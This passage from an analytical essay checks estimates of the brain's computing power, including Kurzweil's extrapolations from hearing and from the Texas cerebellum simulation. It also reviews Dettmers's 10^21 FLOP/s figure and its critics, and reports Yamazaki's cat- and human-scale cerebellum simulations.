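| 1,500 ms | Not reported | None | Learn, near their limit |

The model matches the lower limit and the middle of the range. As the interval grew from 250 to 750 to 1,000 milliseconds, the larger version's blink started later, as an animal's does. The model fails at longer intervals that a rabbit can still manage. Increasing the number of granule cells about a hundredfold changed the upper limit by less than half a second.

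### Lesions, forgetting and relearning

The most persuasive results from the Texas simulation are the ones the group predicted before testing animals, since a model might reproduce known behaviour only because its builders adjusted it until it did. Medina's dissertation, *Cerebellar mechanisms for motor learning* (2000), reports two such predictions.

In the simulation, learning where parallel fibres meet Purkinje cells in the cerebellar cortex strengthened the response near the expected puff and suppressed it earlier in the tone. Earlier experiments had shown that rabbits with damage to this cortex may still respond to the tone, but too soon. The simulation predicted an unusual pattern of responses after damage to only part of the cortex, when some of the suppression should remain. Medina made small lesions with an electric current and found the predicted pattern.

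Medina's other prediction concerned extinction, in which a trained animal hears the tone repeatedly without the puff and stops responding. If the pairings resume, it relearns much faster than it learned the first time. The simulation suggested that relearning is faster because the mossy-fibre synapses in the nuclei remain strong. Extinction reverses the changes in the cortex, but only high Purkinje activity weakens the synapses in the nuclei.

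If that is right, an animal that has stopped blinking should still retain a hidden trace of its training in the nuclei. Medina tested this prediction by reversibly disconnecting the cortex at different stages of extinction and retraining, and the results confirmed it.

The group also used the model to explain what starts extinction. In a trained animal, the tone activates the nuclei, which inhibit the climbing fibres. If no puff arrives to excite the climbing fibres, their firing rate falls well below the usual 1.2 impulses per second. Under the learning rule, the parallel-fibre synapses then strengthen, the Purkinje cells recover, and the blink fades.

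To test this, the researchers infused drugs into the inferior olive of rabbits. They had implanted tubes in 20 animals, but the results come from only the four whose tubes were in the right place. Normally these rabbits stopped blinking to the tone within a session of 108 tone-only trials. With a drug that blocks inhibition of the climbing fibres, they kept responding throughout the session. With a drug that blocks excitation instead, the learned blink disappeared over about 60 trials even though the stimulation near the eye continued. Both results fit the model, but the researchers presented the simulation as a way to interpret them, so they are weaker evidence than Medina's two predictions that the simulation can predict results in advance.

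The fitted results include each cell type's firing properties, the background activity and the speed of learning. The group couldn't have fitted the lesion and relearning results, because the animal data didn't exist yet. The range of workable intervals falls between these two cases. The group knew the rabbit data while developing the model, but the model's failures at long intervals show that the group didn't simply adjust the parameters until everything matched.

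Kurzweil (2007) said in a talk that researchers had tested the simulation on skill formation and got results similar to those from the real cerebellum. That is broadly fair for eyelid conditioning, but "skill formation" suggests something much wider, like learning to walk or catch a fly ball, the examples he gave later in the talk.

### A million granule cells

Kurzweil also said in 2007 that the simulation "can easily be scaled up". Li, Hausknecht, Mauk and the computer scientist Peter Stone scaled it up to 1,048,576 granule cells. The rest of the model was much smaller, with 1,024 mossy fibres, 1,024 Golgi cells, 512 stellate cells, 128 basket cells, 32 Purkinje cells and 8 nucleus cells. The published total of 1,051,308 implies that there were also four cells in the inferior olive.

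More granule cells allowed more realistic wiring. In a real cerebellum, a Purkinje cell receives 80,000 granule-cell inputs. In the smaller model it received about 500, or 1/160 as many, and in the larger one it received 32,768, more than a third of the real number.

The program updated every cell once per simulated millisecond. A version that ran as a single sequence of instructions took about 600 seconds to simulate five seconds, 120 times slower than real time. Spreading the work over eight processor cores only doubled the speed, because the program was limited by how fast it could move data to and from memory. Each granule cell needed 128 bytes of data, so the program had to move about 128 megabytes at every step, or 128 gigabytes a second to keep up with real time. Carlsmith's warning that FLOP/s leave out the movement of data applies here.

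Graphics processors suited the job better because they move data quickly and can apply the same instructions to many cells at once. An Nvidia GTX 580 card took nine seconds to simulate five, or 1.8 times as long as real time. Two slightly older cards together took six seconds. The 12,000-cell model needed about four seconds on a high-performance workstation, so the larger model took only about twice as long with nearly a hundred times as many granule cells. The two models ran on different hardware, however, so this doesn't mean that the number of calculations only doubled.

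Hausknecht and colleagues wrote that every change in the model's size required laborious retuning, which had kept them from exploring other sizes. The model was still more than four orders of magnitude smaller than the human cerebellum.

### Balancing poles and reading digits

The cerebellum's uniform wiring suggests that each part may perform the same basic computation on different inputs. If so, a model developed for blinking should be able to learn other tasks. Li and colleagues tried the model on balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart, a standard test of control programs.

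The researchers gave the model two copies of its output circuit, one to push the cart left and one to push it right. Both received input from the same granule cells. Groups of 30 mossy fibres signalled the pole's angle, speed and acceleration, and climbing fibres signalled each circuit's errors.

At first the researchers sent the error signal only once the pole had tilted too far to recover. The model balanced the pole by the third trial but then lost the skill, relearned it and lost it again. While it succeeded it received no error signals, and without them its extinction mechanism erased what it had learned. The researchers solved this by making error signals more likely the further the pole leaned, so that the model still received some when it was performing well.

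In a harder version, Hausknecht and colleagues also required the cart to stay on a limited track. The simulation could do this for a million steps, or about 16 minutes of simulated time, within eight attempts. Q-learning, a standard learning program, needed nearly a thousand attempts, but the researchers chose it for its simplicity and said it was far from the best method available.

They also said that the simulation used the same parameters in every task, but their list of settings shows that they increased both learning steps in the cortex about seventeenfold for pole balancing, from 0.0027 to 0.045 and from 0.0003 to 0.005. The test shows that the circuit can learn a different task, but its eight attempts are little evidence of how quickly an animal would learn.

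The other tasks gave mixed results:

- **Driving a simulated car at a target speed.** The model worked the accelerator and brake. It did best of the learning methods over the first 400 attempts, but an automatically adjusted conventional controller then overtook it.
- **Keeping a simulated robot upright when a heavy ball hit it.** The model succeeded in 68 percent of trials when the researchers based its error signal on a known solution. With errors from the robot's own motion sensors, it never succeeded. Those errors arrived after the impact, and the model could not learn to act far enough ahead of them.
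- **Telling patterns apart.** It learned all the basic logical combinations of two inputs, such as "A or B but not both". It could hardly distinguish the sequence B, A, C from A, B, C.
- **Reading handwritten digits.** Ten copies of the model, each trained on one digit, identified 80 percent of 150 test images. A simple single-layer neural network reached 88 percent with much less computation.

Hausknecht and colleagues concluded that the simulation learns well when frequent error signals indicate what it should be doing at that moment. It does poorly when error signals arrive late and have to be traced to an earlier action. The team thought a more capable model might need other brain regions, particularly the basal ganglia, which many researchers associate with learning from delayed rewards.

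In all these tasks, the researchers had to decide how to represent the world in the model's inputs and what counted as an error. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the brain does this for the cerebellum. When a person learns to balance on a bicycle, nobody supplies an error signal for each lean, so some part of the brain must do work that the tests leave out.

### Later work and a dispute about timing

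The lab kept trying to extend the range of intervals the model could learn. In the dissertation *Timing in the cerebellum* (2015), Wen-Ke Li added inhibition between Golgi cells, and the model then matched animals better at longer intervals. When Li removed the one-way connections, in which one Golgi cell inhibits another but is not inhibited by it in return, the model became much worse at keeping time.

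In *Feedback inhibition underlies new computational functions of cerebellar interneurons*, researchers used the simulation to study feedback inhibition from Purkinje cells to stellate and basket cells. Without this inhibition, activity in the simulated stellate and basket cells was unrelated to the learned blink. The researchers then added connections to match what they had seen in slices of brain tissue and compared the simulation with living animals.

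The Texas model keeps time through the changing activity of its granule cells, and its Purkinje cells only respond to the inputs they receive. *Internal Clocks, mGluR7 and Microtubules*, a review, describes evidence from single-cell experiments that Purkinje cells themselves learn how long to pause, without a timing signal from the cells that feed them. If that is correct, the model produces well-timed blinks by a different mechanism from the brain's. It might still be a useful functional model, but we could no longer infer much from its computing requirements about the computing power needed to imitate the real circuit. The matter isn't settled, and Li's results show that a network of simple cells can keep time over at least part of the range.

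Other groups have continued to build models around eyeblink conditioning. In *Mesoscale simulations predict the role of synergistic cerebellar plasticity* (2024), Geminiani, Casellato and colleagues used it to study how learning at several sites works together. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025) proposed that the cerebellum learns by reinforcement, the kind of learning at which the Texas model did worst. It tested this on eyeblink conditioning too, with an air puff half a second into a one-second tone and 500 training episodes in each of ten runs. That task has no long delay between action and error, so it doesn't address the failure with the robot.

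### Abilities outside the tests

The Texas papers never tested the coordination of many muscles. The pole task came closest, but its two circuits only pushed a cart in opposite directions and could not communicate directly. Reaching for a cup requires the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers to move together, and each movement disturbs the others. Li and colleagues acknowledged that more complex coordination might need communication between circuits.

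They didn't test eye movements either, although adaptation of the reflex that steadies the gaze when the head turns is one of the best-studied forms of cerebellar learning. In one version of the pole task, they had the mossy fibres carry signals as they do for this reflex, and the model learned poorly. Yamazaki and Nagao (2012), in *A Computational Mechanism for Unified Gain and Timing Control in the Cerebellum*, had more success with a different simulation. Their model, originally designed to explain eyeblink timing, reproduced some features of how the eyes learn to follow a moving scene.

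The cerebellum also seems to contribute to language, planning and other mental abilities, and damage to it can impair them. The Texas group had no model of that contribution to test. Reading digits doesn't test it either, because the researchers chose that task as a computing benchmark, not because the cerebellum is known to do it.

The uniform circuit gives some reason to think these untested abilities wouldn't need a different kind of simulation. A patch that helps with grammar has much the same cell types and wiring as one that times a blink, so simulating each of its neurons for a second might take about the same amount of computing. It is therefore reasonable to scale up the computing estimate, but this doesn't show that a larger simulation would work. Even when timing blinks, the model couldn't learn some intervals that a rabbit can.

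## The arithmetic behind 10^14 and 10^15

Kurzweil gave each of his two extrapolations only a few sentences in the third chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Both scale up by number of neurons. For hearing, the calculation is:

10^11 cps to locate sounds as well as people do × 10^3 = 10^14 cps

He multiplied by 1,000 because, by his account, the areas of auditory cortex responsible for this task contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. For the cerebellum, he first worked out a figure per neuron:

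10^8 cps ÷ 10^4 neurons = 10^4 cps per neuron

10^4 cps per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 10^15 cps

Kurzweil multiplied correctly, so any error must be in the inputs or in the decision to scale by neuron count. He gives the share as "at least" 0.1 percent, so on his own terms 10^14 is the highest total that his starting figure supports. If the share were 1 percent, the scaling factor would be 100 and the hearing total only 10^13.

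### Sources of the two starting figures

Kurzweil credited the 10^11 figure to Watts. His notes to the passage list a 1993 conference paper by Watts on simulating networks of spiking neurons, a 2000 paper on a mathematical model of the cochlea, and the patent application containing the definition of ITD he quoted, but he cited none of them for the figure. It probably came from Watts directly, since Kurzweil advised his company. In another note to the same chapter, Kurzweil cited a dated private communication from the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, but he recorded nothing similar for Watts.

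The Texas figure has even less support. Kurzweil attached no note to the sentence containing 10^8 cps, and he didn't name the version of the simulation or the computer it ran on. Readers can't tell whether 10^8 is a count of the operations the program performed, the peak capacity of a machine, or an estimate based on the program's design. The first two could easily differ by a factor of ten.

The missing sources don't make the numbers wrong. Both tasks are simple enough for a count of the operations to give a rough check.

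### Counting the operations needed to locate a sound

Suppose a program splits the signal from each ear into 1,000 frequency channels, takes 44,100 samples a second (the rate used on compact discs) and spends 20 operations on each filter for each sample. That allowance is generous, because a filter of the type Watts used needs about nine. The filtering takes:

2 ears × 1,000 channels × 44,100 samples × 20 operations = 1.8 × 10^9 operations per second

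The program then has to compare the two ears. At this sampling rate, 60 delays are enough to cover almost the whole range of ITDs, up to about 700 microseconds in either direction. Each comparison takes one multiplication and one addition:

1,000 channels × 44,100 samples × 60 delays × 2 operations = 5.3 × 10^9 operations per second

The total is about 7 × 10^9, one fourteenth of Kurzweil's figure. Multiplying the total by 1,000 gives a whole-brain estimate of 7 × 10^12.

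Finer timing would take more computation. People can detect differences of about 10 microseconds, and a program that tested delays in steps that small would need 100,000 samples a second and about 140 delays. With the extra filtering, that comes to 3.2 × 10^10 operations per second. However, because the match score rises and falls smoothly as the delay changes, a program can get the same precision with less computation by estimating where the score peaks between two samples.

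A more likely reason for the gap is that Watts had a bigger job in mind. Kurzweil introduced the figure while describing "stream separation", the task of telling apart several people on a conference call, and he said that it draws on pitch and on speech cues, some of them specific to a language. Pitch can be expensive. If the program compares each channel with delayed copies of itself, and has to find voices as low as 50 Hz, it must test delays of up to 20 milliseconds, or 882 samples:

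1,000 channels × 44,100 samples × 882 delays × 2 operations = 7.8 × 10^10 operations per second

Adding this to the first count gives 8.5 × 10^10, close to 10^11. Watts may well have used a more efficient method, so this total doesn't show how he reached his number, but it suggests that 10^11 is a reasonable allowance for separating voices and a high one for finding direction alone.

The figure was also roughly 20 to 70 times what the 1.4 GHz machine that ran Watts's early models could deliver. Kurzweil put the personal computers of 2005 at just over 10^9 cps. Computing power was a constraint on the project, and Watts named a sufficiently capable computing platform as one of three things it needed, along with knowledge of neuroscience and long-term funding. The figure was therefore probably a projection of what human-level performance would take, which is a weaker basis for an estimate than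 the computing power a finished program uses.

### How much of the brain locates sounds?

Kurzweil's 0.1 percent amounts to 100 million of the brain's 10^11 neurons. The lecture slides by Cariani, Oxenham and Tramo put the primary auditory cortex at about 10 million, or 0.01 percent. If those cells did all the processing, the scaling factor would be 10^4 and the total 10^15. The count reaches 100 million only if it includes other areas of cortex, which also process speech, music and much else that a program that only locates sounds does not handle.

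The cortex is also the wrong place to look for the first steps, which happen in the brainstem and midbrain. The structures involved have many fewer neurons than the cortex. Kurzweil gave no count for them, but suppose that they contain a million neurons altogether. They would then make up 0.001 percent of the brain, and his 10^11 cps would scale up to:

10^11 cps × 10^5 = 10^16 cps

Every tenfold reduction in the assumed number of neurons raises the total tenfold. A count of 100,000 would give 10^17.

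This version is unfair, though, because it divides the operations needed for a large task by the size of a region that does only part of it. The brainstem and midbrain don't interpret language-specific speech cues. Pairing the smaller region with the smaller task, which takes the 7 × 10^9 operations counted above, gives 7 × 10^14. The lower operation count reduces the estimate while the smaller region raises it, and the total is within a factor of ten of Kurzweil's.

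That near-agreement is partly luck, and any estimate scaled up from the brainstem may also be too high. Brainstem neurons that compare arrival times work to a precision of microseconds, which most of the brain doesn't need. If they require more computing than an average neuron, multiplying their requirement by the number of neurons in the brain overestimates the total.

### Ten operations per millisecond

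The cerebellum calculation uses Kurzweil's figure of 10^4 calculations per second (cps) per neuron. The Texas program updated every cell once per simulated millisecond, or 1,000 times per simulated second, so that figure allows ten calculations per update.

The equations for a granule cell show what those operations have to cover. The leak takes a subtraction and a multiplication. The cell has two kinds of input, from mossy fibres and Golgi cells. For each, the program subtracts one voltage from another, multiplies the difference by the input's strength and active fraction, and reduces that fraction slightly for the next step. That takes four operations per input, or eight for both. Adding up the currents and updating the cell's voltage takes about four more, and moving the threshold and checking whether the cell fires takes about another four. The total is about 18 operations, some of which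 a careful programmer could combine.

Ten is thus about right for the cell itself, but it leaves little or nothing for passing impulses between cells or adjusting synapses. The simulation could have needed several times 10^8 operations a second. The later report by Li and colleagues doesn't settle this, because a workstation that ran the small model at close to real time could have performed billions of operations a second.

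The larger problem is that nearly all of the 10^4 neurons were granule cells, which are among the simplest neurons in the brain. Most of the brain's neurons are also granule cells, so the sample is fair in that respect. But a granule cell receives signals from only about four mossy fibres, whereas a neuron in the cerebral cortex can have 10,000 inputs. If each input carries 10 impulses a second, the cortical neuron receives 100,000 signals a second. Even at one operation per signal, that is ten times Kurzweil's figure for a neuron.

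Even a smaller difference would matter. If each of the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum needs four times as much computing as a granule cell, together they need about as much as the entire cerebellum.

### Rescaling the cerebellum by synapses and by mass

One way to allow for the extra connections is to scale by synapses. The simulation had about 300,000 of them, or 30 per neuron, so its 10^8 cps works out at about 330 cps per synapse. For a brain with 10^14 synapses:

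330 cps per synapse × 10^14 synapses = 3 × 10^16 cps

With 10^15 synapses, the upper end of the usual range, the total is 3 × 10^17.

This probably overcorrects. Most of the 330 cps is for updating the cells, and a cortical neuron with thousands of synapses doesn't have to update its voltage thousands of times more often. It makes more sense to count the computation for cells and signals separately. Kurzweil's 10^4 cps for each of 10^11 neurons comes to 10^15. If each of 10^14 synapses handles 10 impulses a second, and each impulse takes three operations, the signals add another 3 × 10^15. The total of 4 × 10^15 is only four times Kurzweil's figure. This estimate still treats each neuron as a single compartment, as the Texas model did, and including the neurons' branches could raise it a great deal.

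Scaling by mass gives a similar answer. At 10^4 cps per neuron, simulating the 69 billion neurons of the human cerebellum would take about 7 × 10^14 cps. The cerebellum is about a tenth of the brain by weight, so the whole brain would take about 7 × 10^15 cps.

Mass also allows a direct comparison with Moravec's estimate from the retina. Moravec calculated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and movement ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions to reproduce each detection. That makes 10^9 instructions per second for 0.02 grams of tissue. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives 7.5 × 10^13, the figure Kurzweil rounded to 10^14. When both are scaled by mass, the cerebellum estimate is over 90 times as large as the retina estimate, while in Kurzweil's versions it is about ten times as large.

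### Tim Dettmers's estimate of 10^21

The highest of the well-known estimates also started from the cerebellum. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, put the brain at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million times Kurzweil's cerebellar figure. He argued that Kurzweil had relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and that later discoveries had made neurons look much more complicated. His main example was the dendritic spike, an electrical discharge in one of the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. Such spikes suggest that the branches do some processing of their own before the cell fires.

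Dettmers modelled this by comparing a neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of program common in image recognition. The program slides a grid of numbers, called a filter, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the input numbers they cover and adds up the results. The amount of computation is the size of the input times the size of the filter. In Dettmers's version, the synapses supply the input and the branches form the filter.

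He worked through the cerebellum first because he believed that it does almost all of the brain's computing. He gave each Purkinje cell 100,000 inputs and 1,000 dendrites with 10 branches each, and multiplied both the input and the filter by five time steps. He assumed 200 operations a second for every neuron, which gives about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for 100 million Purkinje cells. The same rule gives only about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 50 billion granule cells, which have about 15 input synapses each. Purkinje cells, roughly a thousandth of the brain's neurons, thus account for nearly all of the cerebellum's estimated computation because each has many synapses and many branches, and the model multiplies the two numbers together.

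The published total has the same structure but uses average figures for the brain's 86 billion neurons:

86 billion neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075 × 10^21

Dettmers called this a lower bound because it leaves out gene regulation, signalling between proteins and non-neuronal cells, among other things. Readers of the blog raised several objections, and he accepted much of their criticism.

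A commenter named Herbert pointed out that a synapse sits at one place on one branch and directly affects the voltage only there. A program can therefore add up the incoming signals and then work out what happens in the branches, without doing a calculation for every combination of synapse and branch. The amounts of computation for the two steps should therefore be added. Dettmers agreed that this was "problematic in my model", but defended the simplification as the best way he knew to compare neurons with deep learning.

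Herbert's objection is the most damaging one. With Dettmers's average neuron, adding 10,000 synapses to 250 branches gives 10,250 operations, where multiplying them gives 2.5 million. The factors of five for time are also hard to justify. A program can keep a running total that fades with time, as the Texas simulation did, and doesn't have to combine five past moments at the synapses with five in the branches. Without them, the estimate becomes:

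86 billion neurons × 200 per second × 10,250 operations = 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

If neurons average 10 impulses a second instead of 200, the estimate falls to about 9 × 10^15, close to Kurzweil's cautious figure of 10^16.

Takayuki Muranushi proposed a smaller correction. If the program stores the result of one stage before starting the next, some of the multiplications become additions and the total drops to 4.4 × 10^19. Another reader replied that this shortcut works only for certain filters. Dettmers promised to revise the mathematics.

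Witali Dunin-Barkowski tested the result against a single cell. Spread over 10^11 neurons, 10^21 operations a second comes to 10^10 for each, including every granule cell. But a granule cell has about five incoming connections and at most 500 outgoing ones, and fires about 10 times a second, so he estimated that it needs under 10^4 operations a second. Dettmers accepted that he had made errors. Dunin-Barkowski's figure is also a check on Kurzweil's, since he counted signals at synapses and got nearly the same number of operations for a granule cell as the Texas calculation.

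Two other commenters questioned the comparison itself. Rick argued that a neuron is more like one filter in a network than a whole network, and Dettmers accepted that this would change the estimate. Anton wrote that a detailed model of a transistor takes far more computation than the transistor performs, a problem for every estimate based on how much computation a model needs.

The objections leave little reason to prefer 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

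### The results together

The table lists Kurzweil's figures with the alternatives. Totals are in cps or FLOP/s.

| Starting point | How it is scaled | Whole-brain total |
|---|---|---|
| **Hearing** | | |
| 10^11 cps (Kurzweil) | Region has 0.1 percent of neurons | 10^14 |
| 10^11 cps | Primary auditory cortex, 10^7 neurons | 10^15 |
| 10^11 cps | Brainstem and midbrain, assumed 10^6 neurons | 10^16 |
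| 7 × 10^9, direction only | Region has 0.1 percent of neurons | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7 × 10^9, direction only | Brainstem and midbrain, assumed 10^6 neurons | 7 × 10^14 |
| **Cerebellum** | | |
| 10^4 cps per neuron (Kurzweil) | 10^11 neurons | 10^15 |
| 10^4 cps per neuron, plus 3 operations per signal | 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses | 4 × 10^15 |
| 10^4 cps per neuron | Cerebellum is 10 percent of mass | 7 × 10^15 |
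| 330 cps per synapse | 10^14 synapses | 3 × 10^16 |
| 330 cps per synapse | 10^15 synapses | 3 × 10^17 |
| **Retina** | | |
| 10^9 instructions per second (Moravec) | Brain is 75,000 times heavier | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| **Neurons as convolutional networks** | | |
| Dettmers | 86 billion neurons | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| With Muranushi's correction | 86 billion neurons | 4.4 × 10^19 |
| Synapses and branches added, no time factors | 86 billion neurons | 1.8 × 10^17 |

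Excluding the first two versions of Dettmers's estimate, the totals range from 7 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^17, a factor of more than 40,000. Most are between 10^14 and 10^16. Kurzweil's two figures are near the bottom of that narrower range, and his working figure of 10^16 is at the top.

### What errors do to the forecast dates

Kurzweil expected his estimates to be imprecise but argued that this hardly mattered. He wrote that if the true requirement were 1,000 times higher than he thought, the Singularity, the transformation he dated to 2045, would come only about eight years later. An underestimate by a factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and one by a factor of a billion would delay it by about 21.

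Kurzweil's reasoning is sound if computing power per dollar grows as fast as he assumed. If it doubles every year, a thousandfold increase takes about ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Kurzweil shortened this to eight years because he thought the doublings were speeding up. If each doubling instead takes a constant two years, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000 causes a delay of 20 years, and a factor of a million causes a delay of 40.

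His hardware forecasts used the 10^16 figure. He expected supercomputers to reach it early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. His chart pointed to 2025 for a $1,000 personal computer, but he thought 2020 was reasonable because of two shortcuts. People could use the idle capacity of computers on the internet, or build chips specialised for repetitive work, which he thought might improve value for money a thousandfold. He gave the cerebellum, with its highly repetitive wiring, as an example of a region that would suit such chips. He allowed about another decade for the software.

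Kurzweil's personal-computer forecast was too early. The V100, at around $10,000 in 2020, offered about 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, a thousandth of what he had predicted. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, can perform about 10^14 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, not counting the price of the rest of the computer. That is 1/200 of the predicted 10^16 and half of Kurzweil's hearing estimate.

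The answer also depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia advertised about 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second for the same card in the very low-precision arithmetic that some AI programs can use. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 1.7 × 10^15 operations a second, and Kurzweil was off by a factor of six. Circuits specialised for repetitive arithmetic perform those operations, so he was partly right about the shortcut.

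Going by 32-bit arithmetic, the computing power that $1,000 buys rose from 10^9 cps in 2005 to 5 × 10^13 in 2025, doubling about every 15 months. If that rate continued, $1,000 would buy 10^16 in the mid-2030s. A requirement of 10^16 rather than 10^14 would add about eight years to the wait, 3 × 10^17 would add about 14, and Dettmers's 10^21 about 29.

Dettmers doubted that the trend would continue. He measured supercomputers with a test that involves a lot of data movement, on which the fastest machine of the time, China's Tianhe-2, reached only 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^21 would take 21 doublings. He put the date at 2037 by Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate, at 2053 if each doubling took 1.8 years, and at 2078 if each took three. He thought a date after 2100 was possible. With the corrected figure of 1.8 × 10^17, the same method requires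 only about eight doublings, which moves the 2053 and 2078 dates to around 2030 and 2040.

He took a harder line about five years after the blog post, writing in an online comment as tim_dettmers that human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He argued that heat, the speed of light and the difficulty of making memory faster would stop progress within a few years, and that hardware could realistically improve by only about another factor of 100. By AGI he meant a system that never makes silly mistakes, and he was much less pessimistic about a system that outperforms people on average. He was still arguing from the physical limits of computation in December 2025, in a post excerpted in OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

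Whether those limits matter depends on how much computing power is required. A 100-fold improvement on Fugaku's 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s would give 4 × 10^19, which is short of Dettmers's original estimate of 10^21 by a factor of about 27 and just under Muranushi's version. But Fugaku already had more than twice the corrected estimate of 1.8 × 10^17, and 40 times the 10^16 that Kurzweil allowed.

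## Simulating the cerebellum at cat and human scale

The Texas group enlarged its simulation to about a million granule cells. Tadashi Yamazaki, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, and his colleagues simulated a similar circuit at a much larger scale. They started from the model that Yamazaki and Nagao had used for both blinking and eye movements, and by 2020 their version had about as many neurons as a human cerebellum.

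| Year | Neurons | Hardware | Time step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 100,000 | 1 graphics processor | 1 ms | 1 or less |
| 2016 | About 1 million | 4 graphics processors | 1 ms | 1 or less |
| 2019 | About 1 billion | 1,008 processors of the Shoubu supercomputer | 1 ms | 0.8 |
| 2020 | 68.6 billion | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 0.1 ms | 578 |

Yamazaki's group could simulate up to a billion neurons in real time by adding processors. The human-scale model ran far slower than real time, on a machine with roughly the computing power that Kurzweil had estimated for the whole brain.

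### Real time up to a billion neurons

Yamazaki and Jun Igarashi built the 2013 version of the simulation, which ran in real time on a single Nvidia GTX 580 card and could therefore control a machine. They connected it to a small robot with a bat, and the model learned when to swing at an approaching ball. The Texas group had simulated ten times as many granule cells on the same type of card, but its program took 1.8 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

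Simulation speed also limits which kinds of learning researchers can study. Gosui and Yamazaki (2016), in *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model*, noted that a program 100 times slower than real time would need about two years to simulate a week. They divided a million granule cells among four graphics processors and simulated five days.

The task was the optokinetic response, a reflex in which the eyes follow slow movement of the whole visual scene, keeping the image steady on the retina. After an hour's practice, an animal's eyes follow the scene more closely. This improvement fades within a day, but daily practice gradually produces a lasting one. Gosui and Yamazaki gave the model an hour of training and 23 hours of rest each day, and its responses changed in the same way. Training weakened the synapses onto the Purkinje cells, and the lasting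 change then formed in the vestibular nucleus, which produces the reflex's output.

Part of that agreement was built into the simulation. In the group's full theory, the activity of the nucleus helps determine how its synapses change. For simplicity, Gosui and Yamazaki instead used a formula that depends only on the average strength of the synapses onto the Purkinje cells. The test therefore shows that the larger network can store and use what it learns, but it is weaker evidence about how the memory moves.

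The cat-scale model ran on Shoubu, a supercomputer at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. According to *Real-time simulation of a cat-scale artificial cerebellum on PEZY-SC processors* (2019), it had more than a billion neurons, comparable to a cat's whole cerebellum. Yamazaki (2016), in *Shoubuで実現するネコ一匹分の人工小脳* ("An artificial cerebellum the size of a cat's, on Shoubu"), reported that the computer simulated six seconds of the optokinetic response in 4.8 seconds. He also said that the group hadn't yet achieved any applications of the model.

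*Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network on a Desktop Multi-GPU System* criticises the cat-scale model for following the layout of Shoubu's processors instead of the structure of the brain. This affects how much computing power the simulation needs, because a network arranged to suit the hardware can run faster than one arranged like tissue. A later project, *Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units*, also ran in real time, and its developers expected that they could keep enlarging their circuit as long as they could add graphics processors.

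### The human-scale run on the K computer

*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) used all 82,944 nodes of K, which was Japan's leading supercomputer until RIKEN shut it down in August 2019. Each node was an eight-core processor with its own memory, and it simulated a one-square-millimetre tile of the cerebellum's sheet of tissue, with about 830,000 neurons. Most connections in the cerebellum are short, so a node needed to exchange signals only with the nodes handling nearby tiles.

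The full model had 68.6 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 79 synapses per neuron. It used 0.8 petabytes (800,000 gigabytes), nearly two thirds of the K computer's memory. The program updated the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time and took 578 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

Kurzweil's claim that a cerebellum simulation is easy to enlarge holds up well in one respect. Yamaura and colleagues ran the model at several sizes, adding nodes and tissue in proportion. A simulated second took 456 seconds with 1,024 nodes and 425 seconds with 40,000, so the computing power used per neuron hardly changed while the model grew about fortyfold. The time rose only on the full machine, and nearly all of the increase came from communication between nodes.

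The team first checked the model at rest. Its Purkinje cells fired 55 times a second, within the range of 49 to 67 that other researchers had recorded in rodents. The cells of the deep nuclei also fired at realistic rates. But the Golgi cells, which help to vary the granule cells' activity over time, fired only once every ten seconds, far below the 2 to 25 times a second of real ones.

The researchers then tested the optokinetic response. They gave the cells that carry visual motion to the cerebellum a signal that rose and fell smoothly, like the speed of a scene moving from side to side. The Purkinje cells' firing varied between 50 and 80 impulses a second, in the opposite phase to the input. Published recordings show ranges of 40 to 100 in monkeys and mice, 20 to 100 in cats and 30 to 50 in rabbits, so the model matched three of the four species reasonably well. The output cells' firing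 varied between 20 and 50 impulses a second, a narrower range than the 30 to 90 in the group's earlier model.

The simulation tested firing patterns, not learning or eye movements. The simulator had no rule for changing synapses, and the team left out the climbing-fibre signal that encodes how far the image has slipped on the retina, so the model could respond to a moving scene but couldn't get better at following it. Even with a learning rule, an hour of training would have taken 24 days to simulate, and the five-day experiment of 2016 about eight years.

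The reflex doesn't need a human-sized cerebellum either. The test used 1,024 output cells, the number of nucleus cells in a single tile, and Yamaura and colleagues didn't specify whether they ran it on the whole network. They expected a full-sized model to be more useful for complex tasks in which many regions of the cerebellum work together. Nobody knows how the regions divide up such tasks. The scaffold model's developers thought that separate patches might each learn part of a task, but they also cited brain imaging that showed all zones of the cerebellar cortex active at once.

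### Peak capacity and arithmetic performed

K's peak capacity was 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If computing time falls in proportion to capacity, running the cerebellum in real time would require:

1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s × 578 = 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Kurzweil's figure of 10^4 cps per neuron gives only about 7 × 10^14 cps for the same number of neurons. K's result is nearly 10,000 times higher, which looks like strong evidence that Kurzweil underestimated the computation required.

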